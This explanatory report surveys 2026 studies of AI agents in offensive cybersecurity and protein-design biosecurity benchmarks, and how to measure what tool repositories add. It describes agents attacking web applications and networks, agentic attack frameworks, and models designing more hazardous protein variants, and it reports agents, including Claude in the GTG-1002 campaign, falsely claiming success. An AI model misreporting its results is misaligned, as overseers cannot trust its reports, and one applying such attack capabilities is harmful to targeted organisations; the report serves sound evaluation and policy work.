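Peng and colleagues also ran one system with 115 tools and with 30. It scored 58 points with the larger set and 55 with the smaller, a difference of about one success. On harder challenges, the version with more tools used more specialised ones, while the version with fewer wrote more of its own Python code. But the larger set made the right tool easier to miss. In one challenge, the agent had a tool made for the type of flaw it faced but never called it.

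The two coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, had only short instructions and a few general tools, and scored 69 and 72. They beat most of the specialised systems, although the best of those reached 88. Some of the specialised systems seem to have held the model back. For example, one made the model write and run a Python script for each test, when a direct command would have been quicker and returned more useful feedback.

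These agents were simple in design, but the researchers had connected them to a Kali terminal, which gave them public security tools. Their good scores therefore show that an agent can do without a complicated framework or a special knowledge base, but not that it can do without published tools.

Agents falsely reported success here too. To pass a challenge, an agent had to find and submit a secret string, and at least six of the 13 specialised systems submitted or accepted a wrong one in at least one run. In one challenge, several agents decoded a piece of text on the home page and stopped there, wrongly concluding that they had finished. The problem persisted when Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 replaced the DeepSeek model. Claude's invented successes in the GTG-1002 campaign were therefore probably not unique to that operation.

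### Tools on a single machine and on a network

Peng and colleagues' challenges each involved a single web application, but GTG-1002 moved through whole networks. Deng, Liu and colleagues tested an AI agent on both kinds of task in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (February 2026). They started with GPT-5.2 and a command line, then added three components one after another. The first was a tool layer with 38 security tools, some ready-made procedures for using them, and a searchable library of manuals and known flaws. The second was a planner that estimated how hard each line of attack would be, and the third stored what the agent had learned.

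| Version of the agent | Web challenges passed (of 104) | Single machines taken over (of 13) | Machines taken over on one network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory store as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer gave the largest gain on the web challenges, 14 percentage points, and none on the network. Deng and colleagues attribute this to task length. Most of the web challenges took one to three steps, so an agent that used the right tool correctly had nearly finished. On the network, agents had to chain five to ten steps across several machines, and they tended to lose track of what they had found or persist with an approach that was not working.

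Their study of 200 failed runs by earlier systems supports this. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or used one incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly or forgot something. The researchers identified and labelled these patterns themselves, so the exact split depends on their judgement.

The 14-point gain mostly measures the benefit of packaging tools well, rather than the total value of public tools, because the simplest version of the agent could already run programs from a command line. The experiment also added the tools, procedures and library together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. With only five machines on the network, the test may have been too coarse to detect a small effect from the tool layer.

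These results fit Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. The group took its tools from public sources and wrote its own software to keep track of each attack, while people made the main decisions. Deng and colleagues found that an agent on a network most needs planning and memory, which off-the-shelf security tools don't supply. Developers have since published frameworks that include both, so attackers no longer have to write that software themselves. Deng and colleagues also released their own system so that others could reproduce the results.

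### Do stronger models need published tools less?

Some evidence suggests that newer models depend less on curated knowledge about tools. Deng and colleagues compared five earlier systems on the web challenges. The systems passed between 27% and 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the gap between the best and worst system shrank. The researchers attribute this partly to what newer models already know, since a model that remembers how a tool works needs less documentation.

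Changing the model also affected scores more than adding a knowledge base did in Peng and colleagues' tests. Replacing the DeepSeek model with Claude Opus 4.6 raised two systems' scores by 22 and 18 points, while no knowledge base added more than 6. Stronger models also succeeded more reliably on the published web server flaw, though they apparently still had the system's library. Newer or better-known models did not always score higher, however. GPT-5.2 scored lower than the DeepSeek model in both systems, partly because it tended to stop too early.

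Models have improved a great deal since those tests. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute had also seen progress in earlier models. Its tests include simulated multi-step attacks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. The institute took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one model family.

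Vulnerability catalogues would matter less to a model that could find new flaws itself, because they list only published flaws. One of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

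But a model that can find new flaws may still use public software to scan a network or test an idea. Irregular's result is for the model together with whatever tools it had, and measuring how much those tools helped would require running the same model on the same challenges without them. Some of what a model does from memory also comes from public exploits and manuals in its training data.

Peng and colleagues argue that no model can know every published security flaw, because new ones appear after its training ends, so agents will keep needing up-to-date catalogues. Results in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* are consistent with this. The model scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

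#### What attackers were using in late 2026

Many real attackers do not use the strongest models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attacks involving AI had risen markedly since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns agentic offensive frameworks, which are ready-made systems for running attacks with AI agents. Developers originally built these frameworks for red teaming, in which defenders imitate attackers to test their own organisation.

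Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the tools the agents run "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The NCSC also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true because the agent runs the same tools faster, searches more thoroughly, learns from its failures at once and costs little. An attacker who could once examine a few organisations in a week can now examine many more.

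The NCSC attributes the lower cost largely to the combination of these frameworks with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Published tools may matter most here, because a framework can supply more of what a weaker model lacks. AI companies also have less control over such attacks. Anthropic was able to ban GTG-1002's accounts, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

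The agency's evidence comes from incidents that organisations reported, so it can't show how much the frameworks contributed to the rise. Cheaper models, better models and more attackers could each explain part of it. Together with the laboratory studies, though, the evidence suggests that the most capable models probably need published knowledge less than earlier ones did, while attackers with cheaper models still benefit a good deal from published frameworks.

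### The case for keeping the tools open

If published tools help attackers, one response would be to stop publishing them. Many defenders think that would make things worse.

Keeping software flaws secret would hide less than it seems to, because anyone can compare a program before and after a fix and see what changed, which points to the weakness. Skilled attackers already do this, and criminals trade private exploits, so a ban on public tools would barely affect them. It would mainly hurt people without the money or contacts to get tools another way, such as the staff of a small charity or a student learning to defend networks. A full penetration test typically costs between $2,500 and $50,000, according to figures that Peng and colleagues cite, while a free tool lets an organisation do at least some of the testing itself.

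Publishing flaws also pressures software companies to fix them. In the 1990s, researchers often complained that companies ignored flaws reported to them privately, since customers who did not know about a flaw could not demand a fix. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Public tools are also easier to recognise than programs only criminals have, because defenders can run them on their own networks, see what traces they leave, and set their systems to raise an alarm when those traces appear. For this reason, Beaumont expected existing detection systems to work against GTG-1002's tools. Martin says the frameworks in the NCSC's warning are noisy and easy to detect, though the agency cautions that future ones may be stealthier.

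AI strengthens the defenders' case in some ways. An agent can test a company's systems every night, while a human team might visit once a year. AI also helps developers find flaws to fix. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. But a fix protects only those who install it, and with so many arriving at once, organisations need public descriptions of the flaws to decide which fixes are urgent.

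Most of the attacks the NCSC has seen exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces, and would have failed against an organisation that followed standard advice. Removing public tools would leave those weaknesses in place and make them harder for the affected organisations to notice.

#### Where the case is weaker

All these benefits depend on defenders acting on what they learn, and attackers are often quicker. A hospital may have to test an update on dozens of systems before installing it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. In a 2006 study, Arora and two colleagues used decoy computers to record attacks and found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks on it. AI could make delays in installing fixes more dangerous by shortening the time attackers need. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the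 NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

The case for publishing also depends on the type of material. A vulnerability description shows defenders what to fix and gives attackers only a starting point, so the argument for publishing it is strong. Working exploit code gives attackers more, as the web server challenge showed, but defenders also need it to check their fixes. A complete framework that runs attacks by itself can save a great deal of work for both security teams and attackers with little skill.

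Many researchers therefore publish in stages. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before releasing the technical details, so that users can install the update. Some code hosts also set limits. GitHub, for example, allows exploit code for research but can restrict it during an active attack.

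Delaying the release of exploit code helps only while turning a fix into an exploit is slow or difficult. If an agent can do it in an afternoon, withholding the code for 30 days mostly deprives defenders of a way to test their systems. In Peng and colleagues' tests, 17 of the 25 runs that identified the published flaw stalled at turning it into an exploit, so a delay would have helped against those agents. It would probably help much less against a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws itself.

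## Protein databases and design tools in biosecurity tests

Biosecurity researchers worry about agents that can search protein databases and run design software, because the same abilities could help develop a medicine or a weapon. Unlike a published exploit, which can work as soon as someone runs it, a protein design does nothing until someone makes the protein. In 2026 several teams tested how well agents do this database and design work. Agents matched or beat human experts on many of the computer tasks, and their designs were somewhat more hazardous when the agents had tools. But the tests mostly cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the model, and none shows that anyone could cause harm with the results.

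### What biologists share, and why

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Their order, called the protein's sequence, largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape affects what the protein does. Protein databases record sequences, shapes and what biologists know about each protein's function. Some also hold results from experiments in which a laboratory made thousands of slightly altered versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked.

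Microsoft traces protein databases to 1965, when Margaret Dayhoff published an atlas of the 65 proteins whose sequences were then known. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that the research institute Biohub has released a map of 6.8 billion proteins, with predicted structures for 1.1 billion.

A biological design tool is software, often an AI model, that predicts or proposes biological sequences or structures. Some predict a protein's shape from its sequence, as AlphaFold does. Others suggest sequences for a given shape, invent new shapes, or estimate whether a change would make a protein work better or worse. A company that wants a laundry enzyme to survive hotter water might use one tool to suggest changes and another to discard versions that probably won't fold, then make only the most promising ones in the laboratory.

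Biologists share protein data because measurements are expensive and one laboratory's results can help thousands of others. Developers need the data to train design tools, and when they publish the tools, other scientists can check the results and improve the methods. Small laboratories benefit most, since they could not afford to repeat the experiments or build the software themselves. But the data and the tools are dual-use. Measurements that show which changes make a protein safer usually also show which changes make it more dangerous.

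### DRYLAB-Bench: designs with and without tools

Most biosecurity tests before 2026 consisted of questions about biology. In October 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University published *DRYLAB-Bench*, which tests agents on design instead. They gave 15 models 30 scenarios, each calling for small changes to a protein that would make it more hazardous in some way, and compared the designs made with and without tools.

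The researchers checked the agents' designs against 187,695 existing laboratory measurements, which they hid from the agents, because making the proteins would have created the danger they wanted to study. Each agent submitted its three best designs, and the researchers looked up how those versions of the protein had performed. About 84% of the designs from the final stage had a measurement. Software estimated the performance of the rest, and these estimates counted for less.

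Each agent first proposed designs without tool results. It could then consult six tools, which gave evidence such as whether a change was likely to disrupt the protein's shape, but did not reveal the hidden measurements. After one revision, the agent could repeat the process for up to four rounds in total. Each agent revised its own first designs, so the comparison was not affected by one condition happening to start with better ideas.

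#### How the risk score works

The risk score compares each design with the other measured versions of the same protein. The researchers first adjust the measurements so that a higher number always means more hazardous, then subtract the experiment's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary.

For example, if the measurements average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, a design that measured 70 would score 1 and one that measured 50 would score 0. The researchers limit scores to between -3 and 3, and they deduct points if a design fails another requirement, such as keeping the protein stable. They average the scores for an agent's three designs, giving more weight to those to which the model assigned higher confidence, and then average across scenarios.

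The score is relative, so it isn't a probability of harm. The worst version of a nearly harmless protein could still score 3.

#### What the score rose by

The researchers also ran a control in which agents could revise their designs but had no tools. The first column of scores below leaves out refusals, and the second counts each refusal as zero.

| Condition | Tools | Revision | Score | Score with refusals as zero |
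|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | No | None | 0.359 | 0.249 |
| Control | No | Up to four rounds | 0.371 | 0.284 |
| One round with tools | Yes | Once | 0.407 | 0.275 |
| Repeated rounds with tools | Yes | Up to four rounds | 0.475 | 0.317 |

With tools and repeated revision, the average score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, and the share of designs in the riskiest tenth of measured versions rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choices would put 10% of designs there, so the models did about twice as well as chance even without tools.

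Wang and colleagues call the overall result a "pronounced escalation", which seems strong for an average rise of 0.116. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 requests, and its score on the few it answered rose by 0.47. Because every model counts equally in the average, those few answers account for more than a quarter of the overall rise. Without that model, the rise would be 0.091.

#### Why the tools' share is unknown

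As a control, the researchers had agents revise their designs without the tools. The average score rose by only 0.012, which at first sight suggests that the tools produced nearly all of the improvement seen when agents used them.

The control was too noisy to support that conclusion. Some models' scores rose by as much as 0.61 and others fell by as much as 1.19. With so much variation among 15 models, a rough calculation puts the average effect of revision alone between about −0.2 and +0.2, a range that includes the whole rise of 0.116. When refusals count as zero, about half the total rise also appeared without tools. Wang and colleagues warn that the control can't isolate the tools' effect.

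The agents cited a specific tool result in 75% of their revision steps and judged 42% of the results to be evidence against their own designs. But an agent can read a result without benefiting from it, and being asked to reconsider may help whatever the result is. In one scenario, a tool's results tended strongly in the opposite direction to the laboratory measurements. Two models' designs became clearly worse, but most of the models that answered still improved, perhaps because of the other tools or the extra time to think.

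The researchers could have tested whether the content of the results caused the improvement by shuffling them, so that each design came with evidence about a different one. If the agents improved just as much, the content could not be the cause. The researchers considered this test but did not run it, partly because an agent might notice that the results made no sense and ignore them.

#### What the models already knew

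The agents reached about three-quarters of their final score before they received any tool results. Some of that probably came from published research in the models' training data. In the 16 scenarios where many models proposed the same designs, those designs averaged 0.67, compared with 0.38 for designs that only one or two models proposed. But in 12 of those scenarios, the best design was not one of the shared ones, so the models were not just repeating well-known answers.

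The results may understate what the models could do, because the researchers kept the models' reasoning brief wherever they could. Five models answered everything, while Claude Fable 5 refused almost everything. Models did not reliably refuse more often in scenarios with higher measured hazards.

### ABLE: good single steps and an unreliable whole

A real design project takes many steps, and an agent that is good at some of them may still fail to finish. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested this in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, September 2026). The test divided a dual-use protein design project into one planning task and eight execution tasks. The tasks included finding data, choosing software, running a design tool and judging its results. The researchers withheld the details that would make the project hazardous.

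The tests covered 15 models, with ten runs per task. Seven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. Of the other eight, Gemini 3 Pro and an older Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4, did best. Both got perfect scores in all ten runs on four execution tasks, including the two that involved choosing suitable tools. Both did worse on tasks that required combining biological knowledge with evidence from several sources.

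Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight execution tasks. To estimate how often it would get all eight right in a row, multiply its success rates on the individual tasks. Four of the rates were 100%, which leaves the product unchanged, so only the other four matter:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

The overall chance of success is about 3%, even though the model never failed on half the tasks. The two steps with 30% success rates account for most of the drop, since together they leave only a 9% chance before the other weak steps are counted.

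The estimate is rough because it assumes that success on one step does not affect the chance of success on the next, and because ten runs per task are too few for precise rates. If the two 30% rates were really 50%, the result would be 7.5%. A perfect score may also be a stricter standard than a usable result, and an agent in a real project could go back and correct a mistake. On the other hand, agents in the test received the correct answers from earlier steps when they needed them, so an early error could not affect later steps. They also received a ready-made plan for the execution tasks.

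Newer models have appeared since, including several in DRYLAB-Bench, so 3% is not a current limit. By the same arithmetic, if a newer model succeeded 90% of the time on each of Gemini's four weak steps, it would finish the whole workflow about 66% of the time.

#### How the human experts did

Eleven researchers with relevant expertise tried the planning task and two of the execution tasks without AI help. On planning, they averaged 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for each of the two best models. They had only an hour for planning, and a model can write a long, complete list much faster than a person can.

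The experts averaged 0.86 on running a design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and above Gemini's 0.76. Experts who had used such tools before scored 0.94, while the others scored 0.72. The experts averaged 0.70 on choosing the best of several finished designs, while both models scored at least 0.90.

The experts probably would not have completed the whole workflow reliably under these rules either. They got perfect scores 50% of the time on running the tool and 30% of the time on choosing designs, which multiplies to 15% for both steps, compared with 30% for Gemini.

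ABLE shows that some agents can operate design tools, which could help people who lack experience with them. But Cai and colleagues did not run the same project without the tools, so their results don't show how much the tools improved the designs. They also installed the software in advance. Installing and configuring research software can take an inexperienced person days, and an agent would have to do it if nobody else had.

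### ABC-Bench: ordinary software and published instructions

SecureBio had already tested agents on biology tasks that depend less on specialised tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) reported results for eight models on three tasks. One was to design pieces of DNA that would join correctly, and another was to write a program for a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The third concerned the checks suppliers run on DNA orders, and several recent Claude and GPT models refused it entirely.

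For comparison, the researchers gave biologists with programming experience up to five hours per task. All the models that answered scored higher than the median expert. On the DNA design task, models averaged between 0.70 and 1.00, while the experts averaged 0.33. On the robot task, models averaged between 0.51 and 1.00, while the experts averaged 0.20.

Those expert scores probably understate what the experts can do at work. Both tasks required code, but a biologist designing pieces of DNA would normally use a program made for the purpose. Liu and colleagues found programming errors in several of the experts' answers, as well as mistakes in biology. The comparison therefore shows that agents are very good at biology tasks written as coding problems, but it doesn't establish that they are better biologists than the experts.

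The agents in ABC-Bench had mostly general-purpose tools, such as Python and a command line. On the robot task, they also had web search and the manufacturer's simulator. They had no AI models for designing proteins, so the benchmark measures what a model can do with ordinary software and public documentation. The researchers think the models did well on the DNA and robot tasks because the methods are well documented. An agent could have learned those methods in training or looked them up during the robot task, and the results don't show which.

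#### A small laboratory check

The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one of the leading models at the time. The model wrote programs for the robot to join pieces of DNA from a commercial kit, and the robot joined them correctly in all three attempts.

The laboratory version of the task was more successful than the computer version, probably because of how the researchers handled errors. In the laboratory, a person tried to load each program and sent the exact error message back to the model, which usually fixed the problem at once. In the computer version, agents had a simulator that could have caught such errors, but they did not always use it thoroughly. Feedback from an outside tool seems to have made a clear difference, but only when someone made sure the model received it.

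The check was also very limited. A person set up the equipment, supplied the materials and told the model where everything was. The kit came with instructions and a standard piece of DNA that the manufacturer knew would work.

### What models added for novices

All these tests leave out the person who might use the agent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared biology novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered mostly written questions, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, each did longer tasks in only one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

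After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. On three of the four question sets that experts had also tried, novices with models outscored the experts. Models working alone often scored higher than novices with models, because the novices did not always get the models' best answers or know when to trust them.

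Both groups could use public databases and search the web. The study therefore measures how much a model helps someone who already has internet access, and it can't show how much the databases contributed. One of the AI services could also search the web and write long reports, so part of the benefit may have come from helping participants find public material faster.

One result suggests that models help novices partly by finding the right material. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the main scientific paper they needed, and the novices with models did slightly worse than those without (0.534 against 0.582). The researchers suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model might have helped most. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence.

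About 90% of the participants with models reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards. The study used models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. ABLE and DRYLAB-Bench found much higher refusal rates in several later models, but other newer models, including all five that answered everything in DRYLAB-Bench, still had few effective restrictions on this kind of request.

### From a computer design to real harm

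A high score in any of these tests falls far short of showing that an agent could help someone make a weapon. DRYLAB-Bench considers one small change to one protein at a time, but changes can interact, and a protein that works in a laboratory experiment may behave differently in a living organism. Some of its scenarios concern ordinary human proteins, and a design that damages one of those in a laboratory does not give anyone a way to harm a person. Wang and colleagues state that their score does not cover transmissibility, effects in a living organism, or whether anyone could build what the agent designed.

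Someone with a design would also need materials, equipment and a suitable place to work, and suppliers may question or refuse an order. Laboratory work takes practical skills, such as noticing that a sample looks wrong or working out why an experiment stopped working. People usually learn these skills from others and through repeated failure. A model can describe the likely causes of a problem, but the person still has to observe the problem correctly and fix it.

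In a trial published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices in a real laboratory access to either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the participants with models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. These were only about four and five people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though those differences could also be due to chance. Even so, the contrast with the large gains in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that success on a computer carries over only partly to the laboratory, at least for beginners.

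The gap is probably smaller for people who already have laboratory skills and materials, and a better design could save them months of trial and error. The tests with novices provide little evidence about that group, and the tests of agents alone don't include any users.

Computer-only tests are still useful as an early warning because they are easy to repeat with every new model and don't require anyone to make anything dangerous. A model that fails at the computer work is unlikely to be much help with a project that depends on it. Success shows that one obstacle has become smaller, but the tests don't measure how much the remaining obstacles would slow someone down.

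### Do general models still need specialised tools?

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that general models are becoming less reliant on specialised software for serious protein design, which weakens an assumption behind the tests of agents with tools. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence that some of the proteins bound to their targets.

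In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company Onava tested 322 designs and 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised tool for the same kind of job, reported a 19% success rate. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the general model was better.

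The successes were also spread unevenly across targets. According to figures in oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, 18 of the 35 successful designs bound one target and only one bound another. About nine in ten designs failed, even though they had passed a computer screening and professionals had made and tested them. That failure rate is a useful measure of the gap between computer predictions and laboratory results for a harmless goal. Binding is also only an early requirement for a medicine, which must then be stable, safe and effective.

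Success rates were much higher in a second experiment, in which the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins. Roughly two-thirds of the new versions still bound to their targets. This task was easier because the models started with proteins that already worked.

#### Where the tools were still involved

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but specialised models did two other important parts of the work, supplying the amino-acid sequences and choosing which candidates to test. A general model that is poor at judging designs could still do well if another program discarded most of the bad ones.

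Computer tests give somewhat stronger evidence for the general models. On a benchmark of designing proteins around a required structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model, which has not been released, met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. oaoage reports that the models remain weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, and that they may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

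The agents in DRYLAB-Bench used tools to judge the likely effects of changes to a protein. Agents may gain less from such tools if general models keep improving at these judgements. On a test of ranking changes by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 and the older GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. Губайловский, in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов*, also reports that new Claude models predicted the sequences of little-studied proteins more accurately than specialised networks did.

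These results suggest that the best general models can now do some design work that used to require a specialised tool. Restricting access to design tools, as some proposals would, may therefore have less effect on people who can use those models. But the models probably still depend on public protein data, which they could have learned from in training even if they never search a database. They also still benefit from specialised software when choosing which designs to make. OpenAI's first experiment tested only candidates selected by such software, so it can't show how many would have bound if GPT-6.2 had chosen the candidates itself.

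## How to measure what a repository adds

Most of the cases so far can't show exactly what the repository added. Some had no comparison run without the repository, and others had too few runs or used tasks chosen partly because the repository helped with them.

To compare such results, let P(m, r) be the share of tasks that model m passes with repository r, and P(m, none) the share it passes without it. Then:

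gain(m, r) = P(m, r) − P(m, none)

Measuring what a repository adds means comparing a model's results with and without it, while keeping everything else the same, including the harness, the tasks and the time limit. The measured gain applies only to that model and that repository. A single figure for a repository is an average over the models tested, and the gains can vary widely between them.

### Adding, multiplying and substituting

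A repository can help weak and strong models in different proportions. Suppose a weak model passes 10% of a set of tasks without the repository and a strong one passes 40%.

| Effect of the repository | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| Additive: 10 more points for each | 20% | 50% |
| Multiplying: twice the pass rate for each | 20% | 80% |
| Substituting: supplies what the weak model lacks | 35% | 45% |

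A repository's effect could be additive if a tenth of the tasks need only a fact that any model can look up, such as a gauge's station number. The effect could be multiplying if half of all otherwise good runs fail on the same file format, because a note about the format would then double every model's pass rate. Substitution happens when the repository explains a procedure that the strong model already knows.

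The weak model reaches 20% with both the additive and the multiplying repository, so you can't tell them apart by testing only one model. The difference matters for forecasting because a multiplying repository adds more points with each stronger model until scores approach the ceiling, while a substituting one mostly helps people with cheap or old models.

Three results from the original SkillsBench show how hard it is to tell which effect is at work. The pass rates come from Li and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

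| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 16.7 | 2.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 23.3 | 2.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | 17.4 | 1.56 |

Haiku, the weakest model, gained the fewest points from skills but had the largest gain by ratio, so one could truthfully say that skills helped it either least or most.

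None of the simple patterns fits all three models. If skills multiplied every pass rate by Haiku's 2.52, Gemini would have reached 79%, far above its actual 48.7%. If they added Haiku's 16.7 points to every model, Gemini would have reached 48.0%, close to its actual score, but Opus would have reached 38.7%, below its actual score. Under substitution, the gain should shrink as the starting score rises, but it doesn't.

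Some of this may be chance. Each pass rate comes from 420 runs, and if those runs were independent, the 6.6-point gap between Opus's gain and Haiku's would have a standard error of about four points. Gemini also ran in a different harness, which could have changed how well it used the skills.

### Do stronger models gain more?

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills helped seven models on 607 tasks from three benchmarks, including SkillsBench. It grouped the models by how well they did without skills. On 103 of the tasks, skills added 29.2 points for the two strongest models and 1.2 for the three weakest.

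That gap comes partly from how the researchers chose the 103 tasks. They mostly kept tasks on which the strongest models gained at least 10 points, and at least 10 points more than the weakest. Over all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by strength. The 103 tasks show that skills can help strong models much more than weak ones, but not that they usually do.

Choosing tasks this way also exaggerates the gap, because each model tried each task only once in each condition and some runs were lucky or unlucky. The weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, scored 2.9% on the 103 tasks with skills, 8.8 points lower than without them. When Yang and colleagues later reran it with the same skills, as a baseline for another experiment, it scored 10.4%, which eliminates most of the reported loss.

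In 86% of the weak models' failed runs with skills, the agent broke a requirement that the skill had stated. When a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrote the skills to make them easier to follow, the weak models' average rose from 29.4% to 38.7%. With the unchanged skills, they averaged 31.4% on a rerun, so luck probably explains only about two of those nine points. How much a weak model gains from a skill therefore depends partly on which reader the skill was written for.

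#### The scoring rule can decide the answer

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 842 tasks and scored the same runs in two ways. When agents earned partial credit for each requirement they met, skills raised every model's score by 5.1 to 7.4 points, so the effect looks additive. When agents had to meet every requirement for the finished work, skills added 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

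In the stricter results, skills seem to multiply the number of tasks each model passes by a roughly similar factor. Seven of the eight models passed 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tasks with skills as without, and the eighth passed about 2.5 times as many.

A skill can raise a strong model's completion rate more than a weak model's even if it helps both equally with each requirement. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a skill raises the chance of meeting each one by three percentage points. A strong model that goes from 90% to 93% on each requirement goes from 35% to 48% on the whole task. A weak model that goes from 75% to 78% on each requirement goes from 5.6% to 8.3% on the whole task, about a fifth of the strong model's gain.

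Partial credit suits a draft that a person will finish, while the strict rule suits work that nobody will check. Anyone comparing two studies has to know which rule each one used. *SkillForgeBench* probably overstates the gains, because a model drafted the requirements by comparing a run that had the skill with one that did not. Even after human experts revised them, the requirements still favour whatever the skill recommends.

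#### Evidence for a peak in the middle

Results differ across studies. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on about 1,000 tasks generated from public skills. Smaller models often gained more than larger ones from the same developer. For example, GPT-5.4 nano gained 18.9 points, while the full GPT-5.4 gained 13.9. But the weakest model in the study, Nemotron 3 Nano, gained the least, at 5.5 points.

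The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a skill registry, and they acknowledge that their method makes a gain likely. Half the score measures whether the agent followed preferences written in the skill, such as which library to use, and an agent without the skill can only guess those preferences. The other half measures whether the agent did the job. Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 93.3% on that half without a skill, so it had little room to improve.

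The later version of SkillsBench shows a similar pattern, with the largest gains among models that started with middling pass rates. Fifteen of its models ran in the same harness, OpenHands, which makes them easier to compare. Based on the pass rates Li and colleagues published, the two models that started below 20% gained an average of about 10 percentage points, the nine between 20% and 35% gained about 19, and the four above 40% gained about 11.

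This pattern makes sense if the weakest models can't follow a skill and the strongest already have much of the information it contains. The groups are small, though, and chance would also produce part of it. If a model scores too low by chance in its runs without skills, its gain looks too large.

*FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests investment tasks, found no steady pattern either. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 gained 0.405 and the newer GPT-5.4 only 0.091, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.125 from the highest starting score. In a survey of skill libraries, Li reports that several studies found larger relative gains for weaker models, but treats this as a hypothesis because the studies used different harnesses and definitions of gain. As the SkillsBench ratios show, such a finding can result mostly from measuring gains relative to the starting score. A forecast that assumes stronger models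 will always gain more, or always gain less, has little support.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on a chemistry test and points on a coding test measure different things. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They expressed each improvement as how much more computing power a developer would have to use in training to match it.

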